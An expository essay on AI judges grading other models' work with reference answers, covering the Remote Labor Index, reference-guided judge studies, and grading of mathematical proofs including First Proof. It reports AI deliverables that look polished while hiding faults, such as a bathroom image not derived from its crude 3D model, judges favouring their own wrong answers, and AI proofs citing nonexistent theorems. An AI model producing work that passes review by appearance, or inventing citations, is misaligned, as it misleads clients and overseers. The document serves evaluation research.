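Most early AI failures on the Remote Labor Index were easy to see. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. These figures come from the evaluators' explanations, so they exclude any faults the evaluators missed. The table gives four examples from the benchmark and one invented example.

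| Fault | What the professional's version adds |
|---|---|
| A video lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Little, because the brief gives the length |
| A house looks different in each picture | Little, because the pictures contradict each other |
| A ring has crude prongs holding the stone | It shows how a professional made them |
| A handsome picture of a bathroom doesn't come from the 3D model supplied with it | A proper model to compare, if the judge opens both files |
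| A beam is too thin (invented) | A thicker beam, but no proof that this design needs one |

A judge could find some of these faults without the professional's version. Nobody has reported a trial in which evaluators worked without it, so it's hard to say how much having that version helps. It probably helps most with faults like the ring's crude prongs, because a client who had never looked closely at a ring might think they were normal.

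In one real case, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic images of it from a 3D model. It made a convincing picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model could see the problem, even without training in architecture, but someone who compared only the finished pictures would have missed it. The Center for AI Safety uses this example to explain that its AI judge passed too much work because it was bad at operating the software.

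The thin beam is harder because looking carefully isn't enough. Suppose that the professional's drawing has a wooden beam 200 mm deep under a floor, and the AI's has one 150 mm deep. For a simple beam with an evenly spread load, the greatest bending stress is proportional to

span² / (width × depth²)

With the same span, width and load, the thinner beam has 78% more stress than the professional's and may be unsafe. But if the AI's design adds a post halfway along, the span is halved and the stress is only 44% of that in the professional's beam. A client who compares the drawings sees a thinner beam in both cases and needs an engineer to tell them whether it matters. If both drawings look professional, the client may not think to ask one.

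The benchmark's standard makes such faults easy to miss. A reasonable client might well accept an unsafe drawing, because a client couldn't be expected to see the danger. An evaluator who takes the client's point of view literally would pass it too. The benchmark also leaves out some work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. This makes evaluation practical, but the scores mostly cover work whose faults people can find right away.

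Faults may also become harder to see as systems improve. In the tests the Center for AI Safety ran in 2026, a second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved the work or the budget ran out. The work got better, but this process corrects only the faults the reviewer can find, so those that remain may be ones a human client would also miss.

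If evaluators accepted all the sound work and a tenth of the faulty work, the true figure would be about 35%, not 41.3%. Specialists could measure the error rate by examining a sample of the 99 projects judged successful, with as much time as GDPval's graders had. For example, an architect would open the model of a bathroom design, and an engineer would check the load on a beam.

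## AI judges given a reference answer

The AI judge that passed too much freelance work had to open 3D models and explore video games. Most AI judges have an easier job. They read a question and decide whether a written answer is right, or pick the better of two answers. Developers often give the judge a reference answer to make up for what it doesn't know.

Giving AI judges a reference answer goes back to MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that researchers released in 2023 along with prompts for having a strong model grade the replies. They found that AI judges struggled with mathematics, reasoning and coding, and agreed with people more often when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 wrote those references, and nobody filtered out the bad ones. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and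 found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference gives 0 because of a missing minus sign, so a judge that follows it will mark every correct answer wrong.

### Prompting and scoring the judge

The prompt contains an instruction, the question, the reference and the candidate's answer, and the model replies with a verdict:

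verdict = LLM(question, reference, candidate's answer)

In single grading, the judge compares one candidate's answer with the reference. For example, if the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book* and the reference is "Shere Khan", the judge should reply "correct" to a sentence naming Shere Khan. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two candidates' answers and chooses one. AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

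Researchers then compare the judge's verdicts with people's, using accuracy or Cohen's kappa (κ), where 0 again means chance agreement. In pairwise grading, if the right answer comes first half the time, accuracy equals (1 + κ) / 2, so a kappa of 0.30 means the judge chose correctly about 65% of the time.

These scores depend on human verdicts, and the people who give them often have help too. Krumdick and colleagues' annotators had finance degrees and could look things up, but they also had the human-written reference that some of the AI judges later received. If a reference was wrong or too narrow, an annotator and a judge could make the same mistake, and the score would count it as agreement.

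### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether an AI judge that can't answer a question can still grade other models' answers to it. They used the MT-Bench questions, after correcting the references, and 160 new questions about business and finance. Experts wrote the new questions and their references, which took about an hour per question. One of the questions is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts.

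Five AI models answered all the questions and also acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from the ones it got wrong. The judges worked with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference. The table shows the kappas for pairwise grading from the paper's 2026 revision.

| Judge | Got it right: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Got it wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
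|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o chose the right answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on questions it couldn't. Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. Using the judge's own answer as a reference improved accuracy when that answer was right, but usually lowered it slightly when the answer was wrong. With a human reference, GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it couldn't answer rose to about 92%.

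An AI judge that can answer nine questions in ten will agree with people most of the time, so its overall score can hide how unreliable it is on the rest. Developers most need a reliable judge on those remaining questions, because those questions best separate strong models from one another.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that a weak judge with good references could beat a strong judge with poor ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when it had human references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. The advantage must come from questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, because on the questions each model could answer, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.86 with its own answers as references, while Qwen's was 0.78 with human references.

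Even with a good reference, some judges were more accurate than others. On the questions each had got wrong, Qwen with a human reference was right about 82% of the time and GPT-4o about 92%, although GPT-4o's questions were presumably harder. Comparing two texts takes some skill. In a separate test with faulty references, many of the judges' mistakes were simple errors in comparing the two, such as claiming that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't.

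In single grading with a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 on questions it had got wrong and only 0.59 on questions it had got right. The difference more likely comes from the mix of right and wrong answers being graded, which affects kappa, than from GPT-4o judging better when it doesn't know the answer. A judge that gives the correct verdict on 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are right, but 0.59 if nine in ten are right, as might happen on easy questions.

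It doesn't seem to matter much whether a person wrote the reference, as long as it is correct. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked about as well as human-written ones. This could save a lot of expert time, because checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one. However, judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. Giving them a human-written reference reduced this bias, and using their own answer as the reference increased it.

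Faulty references led judges to reject correct answers. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than a reference for an unrelated question. Perhaps judges can tell that an unrelated reference is useless but mistake one with a single bad step for a good solution.

### References from a stronger model

Much of what people ask AI models to write has no single correct answer, such as an email or a summary for a particular reader. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether reference answers help AI models judge this kind of work. They used five collections of paired responses in which people had marked the better response in each pair. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 less capable models judged the pairs. The experiment therefore tests how much a stronger model's answers help weaker models judge, with no human expert involved.

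The researchers' main prompt, RefEval, presents the reference as a successful response and instructs the judge to use it to check facts and to see how closely each candidate matches it. With a simpler version, RefMatch, the judge only decides which candidate is more similar to the reference. The table compares both with an older prompt from the LLMBar benchmark and with a prompt by Shi and colleagues that uses no reference. The adversarial collection contains pairs chosen to mislead AI judges. Guessing would score 50%.

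| Prompt | Reference | All five collections | Adversarial pairs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | No | 72.3% | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| LLMBar | Yes | 74.0% | 66.3% | 70.7% |
| Shi and colleagues' own | No | 73.7% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% | 74.9% | 74.5% |

The main comparison, 79.1% against 72.3%, slightly overstates the benefit of the reference, because the two prompts also differ in other ways. Compared with Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference, the gain is 5.4 points. Adding the reference to the older prompt gained only 1.7 points, so the judges apparently needed instructions explaining what the reference was for.

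RefMatch did nearly as well as RefEval, even though the judge does little more than compare two texts. Most of the benefit may therefore come from checking how closely a response resembles the reference. This works when the better response usually looks more like the reference, and it worked well even on the adversarial pairs. A polished response that answers the wrong question may impress a judge that has no reference, but it won't look much like a response that answers the right one. However, the candidates in these collections weren't written to imitate the reference, so the results don't show how well RefMatch would work on responses from a model that had learned to imitate it.

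Smaller judges gained the most from RefEval. Judges with up to 9 billion parameters averaged 77.1% with it, against 70.5% with Shi and colleagues' prompt, which gives no reference. The two largest judges averaged 84.0% with RefEval and 82.3% with the older prompt. Individual gains can partly reflect the change of prompt. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% with the older prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, but about 12 of those 17 points came from the better prompt and only about 5 from the reference. One judge, Qwen-2.5-14B, did slightly better without the reference.

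A model gains little from a reference it wrote itself. GPT-4o scored 87.6% as a judge with its own references and 86.8% without them. When people corrected some of those references for the adversarial collection, GPT-4o's accuracy on that collection rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. This fits the results in finance, where a judge's own answer couldn't give it any new information.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B fit less well. It improved from 80.3% to 85.0% with references from Mistral-Nemo-12B, and to 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B. Both are weaker models, so their references can't have given it many new facts. A reference for a finance question has to contain the right number, but a reference for an everyday request may mainly have to show what the user wants, which a mediocre response can do.

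References also brought the 11 judges closer together. Any two of them agreed 81.4% of the time with RefEval and 76.6% without a reference.

### One acceptable answer or many

The RefEval prompt tells judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This is reasonable if the reference contains everything a good response needs, but a summary leaves out most of the article, and two good summaries can leave out different things. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how a reference affects the judging of news summaries.

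The test used news summaries in which people had marked each sentence as correct or wrong, with 320 wrong sentences and 312 correct ones. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in the summaries with no help, with a human-written reference summary, with the original article, or with both. In the table of results, precision is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, and the first figure in the second row is calculated from the others.

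| What the judge had besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The judge flagged nearly every sentence when it had nothing to check against, and it did the same when given only the reference summary. Giving it the article made it much more selective and raised precision by 0.195. Adding the reference summary to the article then lowered precision by 0.160, which undid 82% of the gain.

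A correct reference can lead a judge to flag a true statement. In an invented example, an article reports that a fire closed a factory, that nobody was hurt and that the factory will reopen in May. The reference summary mentions the fire and the lack of injuries, while the summary under review mentions the fire and the May reopening. A judge with only the reference finds no support for the reopening and flags it, but a judge with the article can find the supporting sentence.

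This doesn't explain why a judge with both texts would still flag the reopening. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing the summary with the reference is easier than searching the article for the relevant passage, because the reference is about as long as the summary and covers similar material. They present this as an interpretation, since they measured only the verdicts. The translation measure COMET showed a similar pattern, depending far more on the reference than on the source when it had both.

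The result comes from one judge and one collection, although two repeat runs gave almost the same scores. Shi and colleagues found that judges used a reference better when the prompt explained its purpose, so telling the judge to check facts only against the article might avoid some of the damage.

Shi and colleagues' judges assessed summaries better with a reference, scoring 3.5 points higher than with the same team's prompt without one. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding because the tasks were different. Shi and colleagues' judges chose the better of two whole summaries, and a reference can show what a good summary for that reader looks like. Kumar and colleagues' judge decided whether each statement was true, and no summary lists every true statement in the article.

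By contrast, the reference answer raised the same judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on Kumar and colleagues' 500 questions with one correct answer. Each question came with a correct answer and a false one.

Much of that gain is mechanical, because the correct answers repeat the reference. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers without a reference and 4.4% with one, which accounts for about nine tenths of the rise in balanced accuracy. The share of false answers it caught, a fairer test of judgment, rose only from about 83% to 88%. When given the background text behind the question instead of the reference, it caught 85%. A test with reworded correct answers would show how much of the benefit remains.

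The starting score of 0.645 was also oddly low. When the researchers showed the judge only the answer, without the question, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, to about 0.79. They suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and reject correct answers that disagreed with it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain. Most answers can't be checked without the question, so the judge probably recognized the false answers in this collection by their style. Relative to 0.79, the real reference added about 0.13, less than half of the apparent gain.

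Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for missing source documents. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check 1,100 claims with and without the documents the claims were based on. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. All three had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

If the full source is too long to supply, an extract seems to work better than a reference summary. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It still found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers gave the judge a source that belonged to another question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with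 12.4 when it had no source.

### References that are false on purpose

An AI judge may seem to follow its reference only because the reference usually agrees with what the judge would have considered correct without it. *Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026, tests for this by replacing true references with false ones.

For each question, the researchers prepared two references, one true and one false, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference. The judge graded all four pairings of reference and candidate. It was supposed to accept a candidate that matched the reference in the prompt and reject one that didn't, even when the reference was false. For example, if the false reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy, the judge should have accepted "Bing Russell" and rejected "Shere Khan".

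The false references came from two main sources. In a random swap, the researchers took another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as another person's name. This often produced absurd answers, such as Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable false answer, such as one describing Iceland as a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions.

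The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The table shows some results for random swaps. Its last two columns cover cases with a false reference, where a judge that followed instructions perfectly would score 100% and 0% respectively.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the answer that matches the false reference | Accepts the true answer |
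|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18% | 9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |

Overall accuracy does not show that the models failed in different ways. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it consistently rejected nearly every answer. It seems to have accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it, which was impossible when the reference was false. Llama-3.3-70B followed its own knowledge more often, accepting the true answer about twice as often as the one that matched the false reference. The small reasoning version of Qwen-3 accepted most answers that either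 the reference or its own knowledge supported.

Scores fell less when the swapped-in answer was plausible, presumably because a judge is less sure that such an answer is wrong. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%.

### The judge's own beliefs

Several results suggest that these failures occur because the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Judges resisted a false reference more when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They also had more trouble with facts that never change than with facts that change quickly, which they had probably learned less firmly.

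The researchers also collected questions that the judge answered differently from the true reference, and used the judge's answer as the false reference. The gap between true and false references then nearly disappeared. The researchers conclude that judges can follow a reference when it agrees with their own answer.

The same result is also encouraging, because on these questions the judge followed the true reference, which contradicted its own answer, about as well as a reference that repeated its mistake. A judge that always put its own answer first would have done badly with the true reference. This judge may have been unsure of its own answers, or recognised the right ones when it saw them. In the finance experiment, too, human references helped most on questions the judges had got wrong. AI judges therefore seem to accept correction fairly readily when they don't know the answer, which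 is when an expert's reference is supposed to help.

Better instructions helped only partly. On SciQ with random swaps, telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although this helped with plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all of them, the model had argued from its own knowledge that the reference was wrong.

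The paper also claims that larger models are no less vulnerable, though they have more knowledge to check a false reference against. The results support this claim for models without built-in reasoning. The drop on SciQ with random swaps was 44 points for Qwen-3-4B and 49 for Qwen-3-30B. In an older family, it was 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

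The results for the reasoning models cast doubt on the paper's claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of AI judges. The drop was 40 points for the small reasoning version of Qwen-3, 14 for the large one and 2 for GPT-5, the newest judge in the study. Two sizes of one model and a single model from another company are too few to establish a trend. Training a model to reason also appears to have a different effect from asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning.

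### When to overrule the reference

A human marker whose answer key gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would probably question the key. The experiment counts that reaction as a failure because it measures whether the judge follows the reference. By the ordinary meaning of "correct", GPT-4o was right to reject "Bing Russell", and its mistake was to reject "Shere Khan" as well.

In some kinds of grading, an AI judge still needs to follow the reference answer over what it learned in training. A company may change its refund policy after a model finishes training, or a test may ask what would follow from a deliberately false assumption. A judge that relies on its training instead of the reference will then mark correct answers wrong. It will also do this if what it learned was wrong. The risk of such errors is the usual reason for giving a judge an expert's answer.

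A simple calculation shows when overruling pays. Let *r* be the chance that the reference is right and *j* the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and suppose that their errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the judge are

*j*(1 − *r*) to *r*(1 − *j*)

In such conflicts, the judge is more likely to be right than the reference whenever *j* is larger than *r*. For the uncorrected MT-Bench references, *r* was about 0.63. A judge that could answer 85% of those questions correctly would be right in about 77% of conflicts and should usually trust its own answer. If experts have checked the references so that 98% are right, a judge that can answer only half the questions would be right in 2% of conflicts and should almost never overrule the reference.

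A judge that knows less than the expert should therefore generally defer to the reference. But *j* varies between questions, and a judge that is weak at lease accounting may still be certain about *The Jungle Book*. It can safely overrule a reference only if it can tell which subjects it knows well. The swapped references tested this only on questions where the judges knew the false reference was wrong. A small error in a reference on an unfamiliar subject is more dangerous, because the judge has no reason to object. Krumdick and colleagues found that such references can be worse than none.

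A single verdict doesn't show whether the judge rejected an answer because the answer differed from the reference or because the judge found the reference wrong. Developers could ask for two verdicts, one on whether the answer matches the reference and one on whether the reference looks right. People would then know which references to check first. On the triangle question, the judge could report that the candidate's answer of 3 doesn't match the reference's 0 but that 3 appears to be correct, and anyone could check this by hand.

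## Mathematical proofs graded with a model solution

An AI judge can often check a calculation by comparing the candidate's final figure with the reference. This doesn't work for a proof, because every attempt ends with the statement it was supposed to prove, whether or not the reasoning holds, so the judge has to assess the steps. One bad step can make a proof invalid, and a valid proof may share no steps with the model solution.

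### Three proofs of one theorem

School algebra is enough to prove that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 24 for every positive odd number *n*. When *n* is 3, 5 or 7, the result is 24, 120 or 336.

| | Argument |
|---|---|
| Model solution | *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1). Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. The product is a multiple of 8 and of 3, so it is a multiple of 24. |
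| Different route | Write *n* as 2*k* + 1. Then *n*³ − *n* = 4*k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1). The sum 1² + 2² + … + *k*² equals *k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1)/6, so *n*³ − *n* is 24 times that sum. |
| Flawed copy | *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1). Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even, so the product is a multiple of 4. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6. The product is a multiple of 4 and of 6, so it is a multiple of 24. |

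The flawed copy goes wrong in its last sentence, since 12 is a multiple of 4 and of 6 but not of 24. The same step works in the model solution because 8 and 3 have no common factor. The model solution omits this reason because its intended reader would know it. A judge who compared the two would see the same factorisation, the same order and what looks like the same conclusion. Testing the theorem on particular numbers wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the theorem is true. The proof that takes a different route is valid but uses a formula that isn't in the model solution.

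### Solutions and mark schemes

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model solution and a mark scheme each help an AI judge. They took 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for school students and the Putnam for undergraduates. Three AI models each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts with competition experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

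The table shows how far six AI judges were from the experts' scores, in points, on average.

| Judge | No help | Model solution | Mark scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

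The model solution helped every judge, but the mark scheme helped more. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from the solution but more than halved its error with the scheme. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, was within one point of the experts' grades 50% of the time with no help, 65% with the solution, 73% with the scheme and 77% with both. The judge also has to be able to use the help. Llama-3.1-70B, a weaker model, was off by 3.9 points with no help and by 3.2 with the solution, the scheme or both.

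Most of the proofs were incomplete, so the judges, like exam markers, needed a mark scheme to give partial credit. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme gives two points for showing that two of the polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, and limits the total to five if a later step is flawed.

Part of the scheme's advantage comes from the experiment's design. The experts had used the same schemes, so a judge with the scheme knew how they had divided the points. When o3 had the solution and a newly generated scheme, its error was 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. Both are lower than the 1.33 with the solution alone, so between a third and a half of the benefit remained.

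*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, derive its own mark schemes. The researchers collected model solutions from an online forum, and the judge picked the ones closest to the candidate's approach. In one version, it then marked the proof directly. In four others, it first broke the model solution into steps and divided seven points among them. The table shows the average error, again in points out of seven, for proofs from two 2025 olympiads and for problems shortlisted for the IMO in earlier years.

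| | Average mark for every proof | No solution | Closest solution | Solution and derived scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 olympiads | 1.87 | 2.32 | 2.27 | 1.26–1.50 |
| IMO shortlist | 1.68 | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.19–1.36 |

Even with a well-matched solution, the judge graded the 2025 proofs less accurately than if it had given every proof the average mark. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but gave the incomplete ones too much credit. The derived scheme corrected much of this.

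In both experiments, AI models wrote the marking schemes from the model solutions, so the schemes contained little mathematics that the solutions lacked. Much of the benefit seems to come from working out the steps and what each is worth before marking starts. An organisation that already has an expert's proof could do this cheaply and would need to do it only once per problem.

Judges seem to need less help when they only have to decide whether a proof is right or wrong. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains over 5,000 AI-written proofs with human verdicts. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was 85.4% accurate at this task, against 90.4% for people, and models were worse at finding errors in their own proofs. A small model trained on the corpus did as well as Gemini, so many graded examples can apparently make up for some lack of ability.

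*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between an automatic grader's scores and experts' scores. A grader's scores can correlate perfectly with experts' scores even if it gives every proof two points too many, so Mahdavi and colleagues also report average errors.

### Excused gaps and unfamiliar routes

A judge with a model solution might unknowingly use it to fill gaps in a candidate's proof. Ma and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this. Adding the solution when judges already had the mark scheme raised all six judges' average scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This corrected o3, which had been too harsh, but the other five ended up giving more credit than the experts did. However, the extra text could have made the judges more lenient for some other reason.

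Without help, o3 gave proofs an average of 0.92 points too many. With the solution, the excess fell to 0.48. It gave one Putnam proof full marks without help, calling it "essentially correct". With the solution and the scheme, it identified an inequality that sometimes fails and gave the proof one point. The judge's own ability also mattered, as it did in finance, where AI judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer. On problems that o3 could barely solve, its grades were 1.4 points higher without help than with it.

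Ma and colleagues also read 50 proofs that their best judge, a version of o3 with both kinds of help, had graded inaccurately. The judge sometimes gave high marks to proofs that were laid out like the mark scheme but had a false central claim, as in the flawed copy above. It also mistook fatal errors for missing explanations. One proof wrongly assumed that a quantity could never be negative, which invalidated the whole argument, but the judge gave partial credit as if only a justification were missing.

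There is less evidence that judges reject valid proofs that differ from the model solution. The researchers list three reasons why the judge marked some proofs too harshly, such as penalizing a false start that the candidate later abandoned, and using an unfamiliar approach isn't one of them. However, even the strongest models wrote a complete or nearly complete proof for fewer than 30% of the problems, so the judge had few valid alternatives to reject.

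The prompt had also told the judge to accept other approaches, which is a common instruction. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) calls the mark scheme "advisory guidance, not a script", and one in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) says the reference may not be the only valid solution. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the scheme strictly instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 and it became too harsh. The same change helped Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous.

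Candidates who take an unusual approach may be more at risk of losing credit when they don't finish. Two experts reviewed the AI-written mark schemes and found that they usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official scheme based credit on how strong a bound the candidate proved, by any method. The AI-written schemes instead rewarded steps of the official proof, so a candidate who proved a weaker bound in another way could lose credit.

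Correct proofs probably differ from the model solution most often on hard problems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and finds that they are more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. If this holds for research, model solutions will be least similar to the proofs being graded on the hardest problems, where judges most need a model solution.

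### First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in *First Proof* and kept their own answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. Nobody formally graded this first batch. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that it first thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. So the experts' answers helped, but the people using them were hardly laypeople. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026), the First Proof mathematicians hoped to help readers "with the relevant domain expertise".

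A model solution may leave out what specialists already know. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), researchers gave an AI checker an invalid proof for the seventh problem. Specialists take for granted that the groups in this problem have a property called linearity, although such groups don't always have it. A checker unaware of this convention could easily object to the assumption and overlook a well-hidden fatal error elsewhere. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers stated the assumption in the proof and removed a second argument that depended on the first.

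The second batch had formal refereeing. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. Two or three specialists reviewed each anonymous attempt, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard, and recommended one of four verdicts. When a proof contained an error, referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Of the 39 attempts, the editors rated 5 essentially flawless, sent 12 back for minor revisions and 3 for major ones, and rejected 19.

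Referees mostly agreed, and their disagreements were usually about how serious a fault was. On the eighth problem, they debated whether one attempt deserved rejection or major revisions. It relied on a "fact" attributed to two works in the literature, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the gap and concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the attempt.

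The standard for gaps also varies between settings. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives AI judges one policy for olympiad proofs and another for First Proof. Under the olympiad policy, leaving out a difficult argument is a substantial fault even if the strategy is clear. Under the First Proof policy, the same omission is minor if the solution states what it needs and gives a coherent way to get there, unless the judge finds a reason why that way fails. A proof could therefore fail under the olympiad policy but pass under the First Proof policy, and a grader could not tell from a model solution which policy to apply.

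The referees' reports compare the attempts with the human proofs, but the comparison was often not enough to tell whether an attempt was right. On the fifth problem, about a randomly changing system, one AI proof used a different argument from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless, but they had to check its argument directly. On the ninth problem, three passing answers differed from the human answer and from one another.

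The third problem is to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians' main result covers all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The best AI attempt proved the inequality for *p* = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as well as for another family of fractions, and showed that it fails for every other value above 1/3. A judge who only compared this with the human answer would have found little in common, yet all three referees recommended only minor revisions to the AI attempt.

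Wrong proofs were sometimes hard to catch as well. Another attempt at the fifth problem cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. The human proof used a different method, so it probably had no corresponding line to compare. More generally, the AI systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and hurry over the hardest ones, so someone who judged by thoroughness would focus on the wrong steps.

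Some faults took less skill to find. On the fourth problem, one system quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's author. A careful non-expert could have looked up that paper and found that it contains no such theorem.

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers considered human referees essential because AI can take unconventional routes and invent results. They used about 30 referees again for the third batch in October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, that wrong answers now earned negative marks, and that the best system solved nine of the ten problems.

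The developers of another system, Ansatz, tried the third batch themselves and used a less demanding check, in which an AI model compared their results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) calls the resulting grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews". Such a check can catch a wrong answer, but it will pass a bad proof that reaches the right answer.

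### When no expert has a proof

First Proof's organisers could choose problems that somebody had already solved, but AI systems now also solve problems that nobody had solved before. For these, a judge can sometimes use formal checking instead of an expert's answer. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. The kernel would accept a properly written version of the proof that uses the sum of squares, and it would reject the flawed copy's step from 4 and 6 to 24.

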